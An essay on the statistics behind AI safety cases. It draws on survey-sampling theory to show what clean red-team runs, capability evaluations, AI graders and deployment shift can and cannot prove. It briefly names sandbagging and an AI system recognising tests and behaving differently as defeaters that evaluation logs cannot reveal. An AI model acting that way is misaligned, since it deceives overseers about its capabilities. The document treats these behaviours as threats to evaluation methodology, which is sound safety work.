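# Separating assumption-free guarantees from model-dependent claims in AI safety arguments

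## When a safety claim needs a modelling assumption and when it does not

Companies that build AI systems usually test them before release and then use the results to argue that release is acceptable. Here, "AI system" means a trained system such as a chatbot, along with the software around it where that matters. Safety engineers use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence can range from a count of bad answers to a mathematical proof, and a single safety case may use several kinds.

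Some steps in a safety case hold whatever the world is like. Others depend on a modelling assumption, which is a premise about the structure of data, behaviour or the world that the evidence does not itself establish. A claim is model-dependent if it could be false because a modelling assumption is wrong, even with all the evidence unchanged. "Model" is used here in the statistical sense of a description of the world used for reasoning, and does not refer to the AI system.

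Suppose testers give an AI system 520 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and get no harmful answer back. (AdvBench, a widely cited public set of such prompts, has 520.) The company could then write any of these sentences:

- "We observed no harmful output."
- "The rate of harmful output on this population of prompts is below 0.57%."
- "The system is safe to deploy."

The claim about what the testers observed requires only complete logs and graders who recognise a harmful answer when they see one. It doesn't extend even to new runs of the same prompts, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random, and a prompt that drew a refusal on one run can draw a different response on the next. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failure probabilities above zero even under conservative test settings, although for several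 of the AI systems a large majority of prompts produced no failures.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 0.57% as the 95% upper confidence bound for a clean run of 520 prompts. A bound computed this way falls below the true rate in at most 5% of repeated samples. The calculation treats the prompts as independent draws from some population. A tester can make this true by numbering ten million logged prompts and picking 520 with a random number generator. People who build benchmarks usually collect or write their prompts instead, and Kaur points out that these tend to come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. The company can still calculate the same 0.57% from such prompts, but the population is then hypothetical, and the bound depends on assuming that the 520 behave like random draws from it.

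Calling an AI system "safe to deploy" requires much more. The test distribution is the mix of inputs used in an evaluation, and the deployment distribution is the mix the system meets in use. Kaur shows that a clean result on test prompts puts no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment unless the tester assumes some link between the two distributions. All the harm might come from a kind of prompt that the test almost never includes but users send constantly. Kaur also wants evidence that the system behaves well on prompts outside the test, since it may only have learned to pass. Someone also has to decide how much harm, and of what kind, still counts as safe, which no test result can settle.

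### Inference from the draw

Survey statisticians argued for most of the twentieth century about whether conclusions about a population should rest on a random draw or on an assumption about that population. *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* (Brewer, 2014) describes how two Italian statisticians, Gini and Galvani, picked 29 of the 214 districts in the 1921 Italian census so that the sample matched the national average almost exactly on seven important variables. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman showed that the same districts differed substantially from the country on other important variables, which Gini and Galvani had not checked.

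Neyman wanted chance to do the selecting, and the reason is a short piece of algebra. Let a population have N units, each with a fixed but unknown value yᵢ, and let Y be the total of those values. The statistician draws a sample by a procedure that gives every unit a known probability πᵢ, above zero, of getting in. The estimate of Y is

Ŷ = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the sampled units.

A unit that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts for ten units, which Brewer describes as itself and nine imaginary others with the same value. Unit i appears in a sample with probability πᵢ and contributes yᵢ/πᵢ to Ŷ when it does, so its average contribution over all the samples the procedure could have produced is yᵢ. The average of Ŷ over those samples is therefore exactly Y.

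That argument holds whatever values the yᵢ take. They can be skewed or clustered, or an adversary can have set them before the draw. The only randomness in the calculation comes from the draw, which the statistician carried out. For an AI test, yᵢ is 1 if prompt i gets a harmful answer and 0 if not, and Y/N is the harm rate on the list of prompts.

Statisticians call this design-based inference. Neyman's standard for it was that, over all possible samples, the share of intervals that miss the true value should stay within the stated limit "whatever the unknown properties of the finite population" (quoted in Rao, 2011, *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*).

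A 95% confidence bound comes from a procedure that errs on at most one sample in twenty, and someone with a single sample generally cannot tell whether the bound is wrong for theirs. People were unhappy with this kind of guarantee from the start. Arthur Bowley, who moved the vote of thanks for Neyman's 1934 paper, wondered whether the confidence interval was "a confidence trick". He wanted the probability that the true proportion lies within the particular limits computed from a sample. Neyman replied that any answer to that question must depend on prior probabilities, and that statisticians should stop asking it.

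### Royall's case for assuming a structure

From 1970 the biostatistician Richard Royall attacked the whole approach. His paper *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory* starts from data on 32 American hospitals, which discharged 3.1 patients per bed in one month. At that rate, an unsampled hospital with 400 beds would have discharged about 3.1 × 400 = 1,240 patients. Estimating a population total then means adding the discharges observed in the sample to those predicted for the other hospitals. The prediction needs a population model, and Royall's assumes that expected discharges are proportional to beds (βx for a hospital with x beds), that the variance is also proportional to x, and that discharges from different hospitals are uncorrelated.

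If the unsampled hospitals were in France, nobody would apply the American ratio to them. Royall says that learning that a fair random draw had happened to leave the French hospitals out would not reassure anyone. A belief that the sampled and unsampled hospitals are alike is what justifies generalising from one group to the other.

The other half of the case concerns samples that are visibly unrepresentative. The simplest estimate of the total is N times the sample average, which is unbiased over all equal-probability draws. But suppose this draw picked hospitals that are larger than average, which the statistician can see because the list gives every hospital's bed count. If discharges are proportional to beds, with an average of β discharges per bed, the expected error for this sample is Nβ(x̄ₛ − x̄), where x̄ₛ is the average bed count in the sample and x̄ is the average in the population.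 The statistician then has good reason to think the estimate is too high. Under design-based theory, the estimator is still unbiased, because other possible draws would have erred in the other direction. A tester whose 520 random prompts happen to include almost nothing in Spanish is in the same position.

I find this hard to answer on its own terms, and few statisticians now dismiss it.

 

Valliant (2025), in *Some History of Using Models in Survey Sampling*, adds that the error from an off-balance sample shrinks no faster than the standard error, so intervals from such samples do not have their stated coverage, however large the sample. Random sampling also cannot answer some questions by itself. If a national sample contains only three households from a small district, design-based methods provide almost no information about that district. Rao, who otherwise favours these methods, accepts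 that a population model that uses information from similar districts can be vital in such cases.

### An error too small to notice

Hansen, Madow and Tepping replied in 1983 with a simulation. Their population departed slightly from the structure that the model-dependent estimator assumed, and they drew stratified random samples from it with the kind of allocation that statisticians use for businesses, where a few units are very large. Rao reports that with samples of 100, the model-dependent 95% intervals contained the true value about 70% of the time. Brewer calls the departure undetectable by most standards, so an analyst who checked the model against the sample would probably have kept the model.

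One of Royall's own formulas shows how such a small error can do this. Suppose expected discharges are α + βx instead of βx, so that each hospital has a few discharges unrelated to its size. The estimate based on the sample ratio then has a bias of Nα(x̄ − x̄ₛ)/x̄ₛ. As an invented example, suppose α is 50, β is 3, and hospitals average 200 beds in the population but 400 in the sample, because the sample favours large ones. Sampled hospitals average 1,250 discharges, or 3.125 per bed, so the estimate for the average hospital is 3.125 × 200 = 625, when the true figure is 650. A line through zero would still look fine on a plot of the sample. A bigger sample with the same make-up would narrow the interval but leave the error of 25 unchanged, so coverage would get worse.

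Royall's side replied that the bias contains the factor (x̄ − x̄ₛ), so it vanishes if the sample is balanced, with the same average size as the population. Royall had been recommending balanced samples since 1973. This is a fair reply to the simulation, which in any case shows that a small error can ruin an interval, not how often one does. But a statistician can deliberately balance a sample only on variables that are on the list. For the rest, Royall grants that random selection gives a good chance of balance, and also that a model failure that does not show in the sample "can produce seriously misleading inferences".

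For its monthly natural gas report, the US Energy Information Administration surveyed about 220 large producers, which accounted for 85% to 90% of the gas in the lower 48 states, and relied on an assumption to estimate the small producers' output. Valliant recounts that in 2008 the large producers raised production faster than the small ones, mostly through shale gas. The agency therefore credited the small producers with growth that they did not have, and its figures for some states were too high. Industry analysts claimed that the error had pushed down market prices. The survey data could be perfectly accurate without revealing the error, because the assumption was about companies that the agency had not surveyed.

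### Using a model without depending on it

Most large surveys now take a middle course, which statisticians call model-assisted estimation. The statistician uses a working model to predict a value ŷᵢ for every unit in the population, then uses the random sample to correct the predictions:

Ŷ = Σ ŷᵢ (over the whole population) + Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/πᵢ (over the sample).

By the same algebra as before, the correction term equals, on average, the total error of the predictions. The interval is narrow when the predictions are good, because the differences yᵢ − ŷᵢ are small, and wide when they are bad, but it covers the truth at about the stated rate either way. In the simulation by Hansen, Madow and Tepping, model-assisted intervals covered the true value 94.4% of the time. *Sample survey theory and methods* gives the general result that in large samples the inference is valid whether or not the working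 model is correct, and the quality of the model affects only efficiency.

The idea also applies to AI testing. Suppose an automated classifier grades a million logged conversations, and people regrade a random few thousand. Adding the weighted corrections to the classifier's total gives an estimate of how many conversations the human graders would call harmful. A poor classifier mainly makes this estimate less precise.

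The qualifier "in large samples" matters most for safety. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion is the sample proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* warns that it performs very badly in small samples when the true proportion is near 0 or 1. With no failures in 520 answers, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only zero and wrongly implies that failures never happen. The 0.57% bound comes from an exact calculation that avoids this problem. Skewed data also cause trouble. Rao describes a case in which a badly chosen set of auxiliary variables gave poor coverage even in fairly large samples, so a model used only to assist estimation can still make intervals less reliable.

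The compromise did not end the argument. Chambers (2003), in *Which Sample Survey Strategy?*, objects that the compromise's robustness is a property of repeated sampling and does not guarantee a more accurate estimate from the sample in hand, and on balance prefers the model-based approach. *Randomization assisted model based survey sampling* reverses the compromise by inferring from the model and keeping the random draw mainly as protection in case the model fails. Brewer would use both together, relying on the model when the sample is small and on the random draw as the sample grows. All of them accept that the two kinds of support fail in different ways, which is the point a safety case can borrow.

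### Four labels for claims

Four labels are enough to keep the kinds of support apart.

A safety claim is *established outright* when someone has directly observed what it describes or proved it about a fully specified object. One example is "Graders found no harmful output among these 520 logged outputs."

*Guaranteed by design* means the claim follows from a random draw or random assignment that the tester carried out. A tester who draws 520 prompts at random from last month's log, runs each once and finds no harm can put a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate for that log under the settings used in the test. *Design-based predictive inference* describes inference from such samples as "valid by construction". A bound calculated this way can still fall below the true harm rate, but in at most 5% of random draws.

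*Conditional and checkable* means that the claim follows if a stated assumption holds, and that available data could show the assumption to be false. For example, the company might apply last month's bound to this month's traffic, assuming users still send the same mix of prompts. It could test that assumption against this month's log. But the check has to be able to catch an error large enough to matter. The assumption in the 1983 simulation could be checked, but it would have passed the usual checks.

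A claim is *conditional and uncheckable* if it follows from a stated assumption that the available data cannot test. Suppose an AI system fails every attempt at a dangerous task, and the company concludes that it lacks the ability. This conclusion assumes that the system was not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the evaluation. The logs cannot test that assumption, because they would look the same if the system had the ability and hid it in every test. The label depends on the available data, so it can change if someone finds a new way to test the assumption.

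Every claim about the world still rests on some premises. Even the count of harmful outputs depends on honest records, and the bound also depends on a working random number generator. Rao lists measurement error, gaps in coverage and missing responses as survey problems that need models under any approach. The equivalents in an AI test are graders who misjudge answers, a log that omits some customers, and runs that crash. If the company drops the crashed runs and reports the same bound, it is assuming that they would have gone like the others, and it should label that assumption separately. Valliant uses the name "pretend it's something else" for the common survey practice of treating a sample from a sorted list as if the order were random. Quoting a random-sampling bound for a hand-collected benchmark is much the same practice.

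Brewer says that design-based inference also uses a model, that of the randomization. That is true, but a tester can make that model correct by carrying out the draw properly, whereas a statistician cannot make hospital discharges proportional to the number of beds. An "assumption-free" guarantee is therefore free only of modelling assumptions, and still depends on accurate records and working equipment.

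Safety engineers use the word defeater for a reason that, if true, would undermine a step in a safety case. "The testers reran the evaluation until it came out clean" is a defeater for the 0.57% bound. "The AI system could tell that it was being tested" is a defeater for the step from good test behaviour to good behaviour in use. An auditor with access to the company's code and records can check for reruns. The records may not show whether the AI system recognised the test and behaved differently because of it, since that is a fact about the system itself.

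## What a count of failures in random tests proves

The 0.57% bound follows from one line of algebra. Let p be the harm rate, the chance that a prompt drawn at random from the population and run once gets a harmful answer. Each draw passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a harm rate of 1%, about 1 in 186 runs of 520 prompts would produce no harmful answers. At 0.1%, about 59% would.

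The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 prompts the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174, and for 2,100 prompts it is 0.14%, or one in 701. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound for n prompts is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The bound doesn't depend on any prior assumption about how likely a high harm rate is. If the true rate is above 0.57%, there is less than a 5% chance that 520 random tests will show no failures and produce a false bound. If the true rate is 0.57% or lower, the bound is correct.

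A test with one failure still gives an upper bound on the harm rate, but for 520 prompts the bound rises from 0.57% to about 0.91%. A general method published by Clopper and Pearson in 1934 gives an interval for any number of failures k. Its upper limit is the harm rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have that probability. Anthropic's model card for its Claude 2 chatbot reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates the exact 95% interval as 0.33% to 3.09%.

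That interval applies to prompts, not to the responses users receive. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If each of the four prompts produced at least one, the observed share of harmful responses was between 0.24% and 1.22%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to estimate their uncertainty, performs poorly on small counts, as the textbook interval does. If all 520 tests pass, for example, every resample also contains only passes, so the bootstrap estimates no uncertainty.

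### Moving belief between two harm rates

Much of Kaur's paper concerns how far a clean run should move someone's belief from one candidate harm rate to another. Call the unacceptable rate pᵤ and the acceptable one pₛ. A clean run multiplies the odds in favour of pᵤ by the likelihood ratio

Λ = [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ.

Seeing no failures in 520 random prompts is 0.77 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher rate a probability of 44%, only slightly less than the original 50%.

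Kaur sets pₛ at half of pᵤ because a 50% reduction is the most common claim in safety reports, then calculates how many clean prompts different standards of evidence require. Each column below shows an unacceptable harm rate that a company might want to rule out.

| Standard for a clean run | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift twofold toward the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
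| Chance of a clean run at the unacceptable rate is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 5% row uses the zero-failure bound to find how many clean prompts bring the upper bound just under 1%, which is 299. It involves a single harm rate and no prior. The other rows depend on which two harm rates are compared. If 1% is compared with 0.5%, 520 clean prompts shift the odds by a factor of 14 in favor of the lower rate. The factor is 111 if the alternative is 0.1%, and 1.7 if it is 0.9%. The test results are identical in all three cases, so a company that reports "a tenfold update toward safety" needs to name both rates.

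It also needs to include the starting odds. A tenfold shift moves someone from odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the dangerous rate to odds of 10 to 1, which is no reason to deploy. Kaur accepts this and derives the required shift from the prior odds and how bad each of the two possible mistakes is relative to the other. A regulator who starts at even odds, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, needs the hundredfold row.

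Kaur concludes that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 is stronger evidence than a run with one harmful answer. This sounds odd, but the arithmetic is right. Both results favour the lower rate, because a system with a 1% harm rate would fail about five times in 520. A single failure counts against the system only when the unacceptable rate is below about 0.27%, and it is stronger evidence than a clean run only when that rate is below about 0.13%.

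Kaur then compares eight evaluation suites with these requirements. The comparison uses only each suite's size and assumed harm rates, so it checks the test designs without new runs. StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, would give a clean result to 73% of systems with a harm rate of 0.1%, and AdvBench to 59%. Kaur calls this false certification. Keeping the false certification rate below 5% for such systems takes more prompts than any of the eight suites has, although seven are large enough for systems with a harm rate of 1%.

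Showing that a new version is safer than the old one takes many more prompts. If the harm rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, each of the eight suites has a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the drop, and an 80% chance would take about 3,679 prompts for each version. XSTest has the lowest chance and SafetyBench the highest, but neither measures harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test for needless refusals, and SafetyBench's 2,100 questions are multiple choice. Kaur includes them because companies cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim.

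### Claiming that a dangerous capability is absent

The same counting applies when each trial is an AI system's attempt at a dangerous task and each successful attempt counts as a safety failure. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided test, where "absent" means that the success rate is below a threshold p₀. The tester chooses p₀, presumes that the rate is at least p₀, and rejects that presumption only if there are too few successes to be plausible at that rate. In published data, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited negative findings came from too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

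They also correct for testing many capabilities at once. Suppose a company tests 20 capabilities, each with a 5% risk of a false all-clear. If all 20 are above the threshold, it should expect one false all-clear. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 20, which keeps the total risk of any false all-clear to 5%. The bound for a clean run then grows from about 3/n to about 6/n, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes 597 trials per capability instead of 299. They also derive the Simes correction, which is less strict but requires an assumption about how the test results are related.

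### Prompts that come in families

All of these figures depend on the prompts being independent draws. If a benchmark has 20 templates with 26 variants of each, its 520 prompts provide much less information than 520 independent prompts would, because an AI system that refuses one variant will probably refuse another variant of the same template.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. ρ is 0 if knowing one result doesn't help predict another, and 1 if a whole family always passes or fails together. With m = 26 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 25 × 0.1 = 3.5, so the 520 prompts give about as much information as 149 independent ones. Putting 149 into the zero-failure formula gives a bound of 2.0%.

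Kaur warns against taking that last step literally, because the design effect corrects a variance and 149 isn't a real number of trials. Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly, for instance with a beta-binomial distribution, in which each family has its own harm rate. With the same inputs, that model gives about 1.2%. Two reasonable corrections that start from the same correlation therefore differ by a factor of 1.7.

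Testers also can't estimate ρ from a clean run. If every answer passes, the results are equally compatible with a correlation of 0 and of 1. The testers must take ρ from somewhere else, such as a similar AI system that sometimes failed, and the corrected bound then depends on that choice. They can avoid the choice by counting families instead of answers. If they drew the templates at random, twenty clean families give an upper bound of 14% on the harm rate, whatever the correlation. The same 520 passes therefore support a bound of 0.57%, 1.2%, 2.0% or 14%, depending on what the company assumes about its templates.

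### Probing that adapts

Expert red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour as an attacker would, adjust each prompt in response to earlier answers instead of drawing prompts at random. Kaur argues that a hundred such probes count as one trial, because each depends on the last. A second trial requires a different operator to start again without the first operator's notes.

One red-teaming campaign can still provide more evidence than hundreds of benchmark prompts. Suppose it would succeed against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If it would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The attack success rate, which red-teamers usually report, is the same in both cases.

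Both rates must come from outside the campaign. Measuring the 90% requires a reference system known to have the capability, and applying it to the new system assumes that the new system would respond to the campaign in the same way. The other rate is harder to measure because it requires systems known to be acceptable.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who hunts for difficult cases can't use the results to estimate average performance. They replace the average with two hypotheses. One is that the AI system meets a target score on every subgroup of inputs above a certain size. The other is that a given auditor's strategy will eventually settle on a subgroup where the system scores below the target. The auditor may pick subgroups in any way, as long as each test case is a random draw from the chosen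 subgroup.

Evidence against the first hypothesis shows that a weak spot exists, sometimes after as few as 20 observations. Evidence against the second shows that the system has passed this auditor's test. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the auditor's budget grows, passing the test is equivalent to having no such weak spot only if the auditor's strategy would always find one that existed. A safety case can therefore claim a statistical guarantee that a discovered weakness is real, but any conclusion it draws from a clean audit depends on the auditor's skill.

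Many of these problems are invisible in a typical published result. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. None reported how correlated the trials were. Kaur's proposed template has 22 fields, which a company would complete for each harm category before the result enters a safety case. They include:

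- what counts as one trial, and how many there were
- how many trials failed, counted in the same unit
- how many responses the testers sampled per prompt, and the correlation within prompt families
- the exact upper bound, and another that allows for the families
- how often the same procedure succeeds against a system known to be dangerous
- the strongest claim that the design supports

Most of this takes no extra work to report. The exception is the reference system, and without it nobody can tell how much evidence a failed campaign provides.

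### Stopping when the results look good

Testers who watch results as they arrive may be tempted to stop when the results look good, which makes false claims more likely. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents that play games such as poker, simulated 2,000 leaderboard entries with no real effect and recalculated an ordinary confidence interval as the hands came in. Stopping at the first favourable result produced a false claim of an effect in 61% of entries, typically after about 59 hands. Zhou and colleagues note that continuously checking an ordinary test guarantees an eventual false alarm, so the figure would reach 100% if the hands continued without limit.

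*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the remedy as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and before each prompt stakes everything on a pass, at odds that would be fair if the harm rate were 1%. Each pass multiplies the money by 1/0.99, and a failure loses it all. If the true rate is 1% or more, the bets are fair or unfavorable to the gambler. By Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is then at most one in 20, no matter when or why they stop. Reaching $20 takes 299 passes in a row.

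A tester who accepts only a perfect record, counted from the first prompt, can check the results as often as they like and still needs the same 299 prompts as before. Restarting after a failure undermines the test. At a harm rate of 1%, a company that discards every failed run and draws a new one has a 64% chance of getting a clean run of 299 within 20 attempts.

A gambler who stakes half the money each time can survive a failure but wins more slowly. Reaching $20 takes 595 passes if there are no failures, or 733 passes if there is one. A tester who fixes the sample size in advance can tolerate one failure in 473 prompts, so keeping the freedom to stop at any time requires more prompts.

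The half-stake winnings are also the inverse of Kaur's likelihood ratio for 1% against 0.5%. Treating this ratio as a bet gives a guarantee that needs no prior. If the harm rate is 1% or more, the chance of ever seeing a tenfold shift toward safety is at most 10%. The shift in belief still depends on the chosen pair of rates, but a poor choice only means that more trials are needed to reach this guarantee. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a related method, the sequential probability ratio test, which updates such a ratio after each trial and stops when it reaches a preset limit. When the capability is absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a test of fixed size.

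According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Bayesian methods make stopping rules irrelevant only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. The paper describes the unconditional claim, which some people hold, as folklore.

A developer can fix or plan for a known failure, so it may care more about kinds of failure that testing has not yet revealed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the betting method to bound the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure. The bound holds simultaneously at every point in testing. It requires a consistent rule for what counts as new. It also requires either independent draws from the population of interest or draws whose odds the tester knows and can correct for.

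They tried it on sessions from coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the chance of a new kind below 10%. That bound is much weaker than the bound of about 0.1% that the rule of three would give for 3,045 clean sessions, because new kinds of failure kept appearing.

### Graders that make mistakes

Few companies can pay people to read every answer, so another AI system usually does the grading. Suppose this grader catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 0.5% of answers are harmful, it flags

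0.8 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 99.5% = 1.4%,

nearly three times the true rate. In a clean run the danger is the opposite. If a grader misses half of all harmful answers and 520 answers produce no flags, the 0.57% bound applies to flags, and the bound on harm is twice as high, at 1.15%.

A larger sample makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong number. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared AI systems by the share of contests that an AI grader judged each to have won. When the grader's bias was substantial, uncorrected intervals contained the true value 0% of the time, while corrected intervals contained it at roughly their stated rate.

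One way to correct the rate is to estimate the grader's two error rates on a sample that people have also labelled, then solve the equation above for the true harm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this and widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in both the test set and the labelled set. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to test whether the failure rate is below a chosen limit.

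The difficulty for safety is finding enough failures to estimate how many the grader misses. One of Feng and colleagues' main comparisons uses 100 human labels and a failure limit of 25%, so a system at the limit would produce about 25 failures. At a harm rate of 0.5%, 100 labels would usually include no failures.

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the grader's average over a large set of N outputs and subtract its average error on a small set of n outputs that people have also graded:

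estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) − yᵢ].

Here f is the grader's verdict, y is the human verdict, and x̃ and x are outputs in the large and the small set. As Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge, the method is closely related to the model-assisted estimator from survey sampling, and the grader's mistakes cancel on average in the same way. The only assumption about the grader is that nobody trained or adjusted it on these outputs. Both sets must come from the same population, which random selection for human grading ensures, and the method treats the human verdicts as the truth. The standard confidence intervals are for large samples, but versions for small samples exist.

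The method can be valid without being useful, particularly when harms are rare. Suppose the grader from the first example grades a million outputs, and people regrade a random 5,000. They find 25 harmful outputs, 20 of which the grader caught, and 50 false alarms. The estimated harm rate is the grader's 1.4% minus a correction of 0.9%, or 0.5%, with a margin of about 0.29 percentage points. The 5,000 human verdicts alone give the same estimate with a margin of 0.20 points. The grader makes the estimate less precise because its false alarms outnumber the harms. Later versions of the method give a poor grader less weight, but they can't extract information that its grades don't contain.

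Li and colleagues combine prediction-powered inference with their bound on new kinds of failure. To bring the bound on the chance of a new kind below 10%, they needed 896 reference labels on average instead of 3,045, but had to run 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. Their method also requires that every true failure has some chance of getting a reference label. A company that has people review only flagged outputs breaks this condition, and will learn how often the grader raises false alarms but nothing about the failures it misses.

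### Which questions the percentage is about

People who quote a benchmark score rarely say whether they mean performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions or on all similar questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), the US standards agency NIST calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

The two have different error margins. Suppose a benchmark has n questions and the tester runs each one m times. Call the variance between questions B, which is large if some questions are much harder than others, and the average variance between runs of the same question W. For generalized accuracy, the variance of the average score is

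B/n + W/(nm).

For benchmark accuracy, only the second term remains, because the questions are fixed. Running every question a thousand times can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy almost exact, but it doesn't reduce the B/n term. NIST notes that a difference between two AI systems can therefore be significant on a benchmark but not on the wider universe of questions.

The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy if the questions were drawn at random from a wider universe of questions. Hand-written benchmarks aren't drawn this way, so claims about generalized accuracy rest on an assumption that claims about the fixed benchmark don't need. For accuracy on the benchmark itself, the formula gives wider intervals than necessary. Whether the wider universe resembles what users ask is a separate problem.

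In the NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) evaluated 22 AI systems on three benchmarks. They recommend a statistical model that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each system. The model narrows the intervals for generalized accuracy when its extra assumptions are right, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a random draw. Some of those assumptions can be checked, and the difficulty estimates can also reveal faulty questions.

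### Harm with no upper limit

In a failure count, an insult and a working recipe for nerve gas each count as one failure. A company might prefer to bound the average harm per conversation, in dollars or lives. No amount of sampling can bound that average without a limit on how much harm a single failure can do.

Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that, without assumptions about the population, a random sample can't bound the average of a quantity that has no limits. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof, which adds a tiny chance of an enormous value to any population. For example, if one conversation in ten million causes $10 billion of damage, the average rises by $1,000 per conversation. A random sample of 520 conversations will miss that event 99.995% of the time, and will then look exactly like a sample from the population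 without it. A method that is valid for both populations must therefore give an interval that usually covers both averages. Because the added value can be arbitrarily large and its probability arbitrarily small, the interval must cover any average at all. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates state the theorem for quantities with no limit in either direction. Harm can't go below zero, but the half of the proof that rules out an upper bound on the average requires only that harm have no maximum.

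Harm rates avoid this problem because each trial scores 0 or 1. Average harm can also be bounded if the maximum harm is known. If no conversation can do more than $1 million of damage, 520 conversations without harm bound the average at 0.57% of that, or about $5,700. A known limit on the variance can also be enough, but *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) stresses that some such limit has to be known in advance. It can't be estimated from the sample, for the same reason that the average can't.

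Engineers can sometimes build in a ceiling on harm. If a payment system refuses any purchase above $1,000 and allows an AI agent one purchase per session, the direct loss from that purchase cannot exceed $1,000, however the agent behaves. For help with a biological weapon, the ceiling has to come from an argument about the world, and doubling that ceiling doubles the bound on average harm.

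## Applying test results to deployment

A bound from random testing applies only to the population that the tester sampled. Suppose a company draws 520 random prompts from a large question bank, runs each once and finds no harmful answers. It then releases the AI system in a country where 90% of users write in a language that accounts for one in 100,000 of the bank's prompts. If the system answers every prompt in that language harmfully and every other prompt safely, its harm rate in use is 90%, even though the test had a 99.5% chance of finding no harmful answers.

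The 0.57% bound was correct for the bank, where the harm rate is only 0.001%, but it doesn't carry over to deployment. Call the test distribution Q and the deployment distribution P. For any set of inputs that is very rare under Q but makes up nearly all of P, we can describe a system that fails on exactly that set. Its failure rate is close to zero under Q and close to 100% under P. If Q never produces those inputs, the company could run the whole bank and learn nothing about how the system handles them. This is why Kaur demands an assumption that links the two distributions.

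### Two bounds and what they cost

One possible assumption limits the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any single set of inputs:

TV(P, Q) = max over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The inputs on which the system fails form one such set, F, so

P(F) ≤ Q(F) + TV(P, Q).

If the distance between the test and deployment distributions is five percentage points, a bound of 0.57% in testing becomes 5.57% in deployment. Further testing can reduce the 0.57% but not the five points added for the distance.

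The other assumption limits how much likelier any input can become. If no input is more than c times as likely in deployment as in the test, then adding up over the failures gives

P(F) ≤ c × Q(F).

If inputs can be up to ten times likelier in use than in testing (c = 10), the bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. The true failure rate in use could be that high, because all the failures might fall on inputs that are ten times likelier there. Testing ten times as many prompts, about 5,200, without a failure brings the deployment bound back down to 0.57%.

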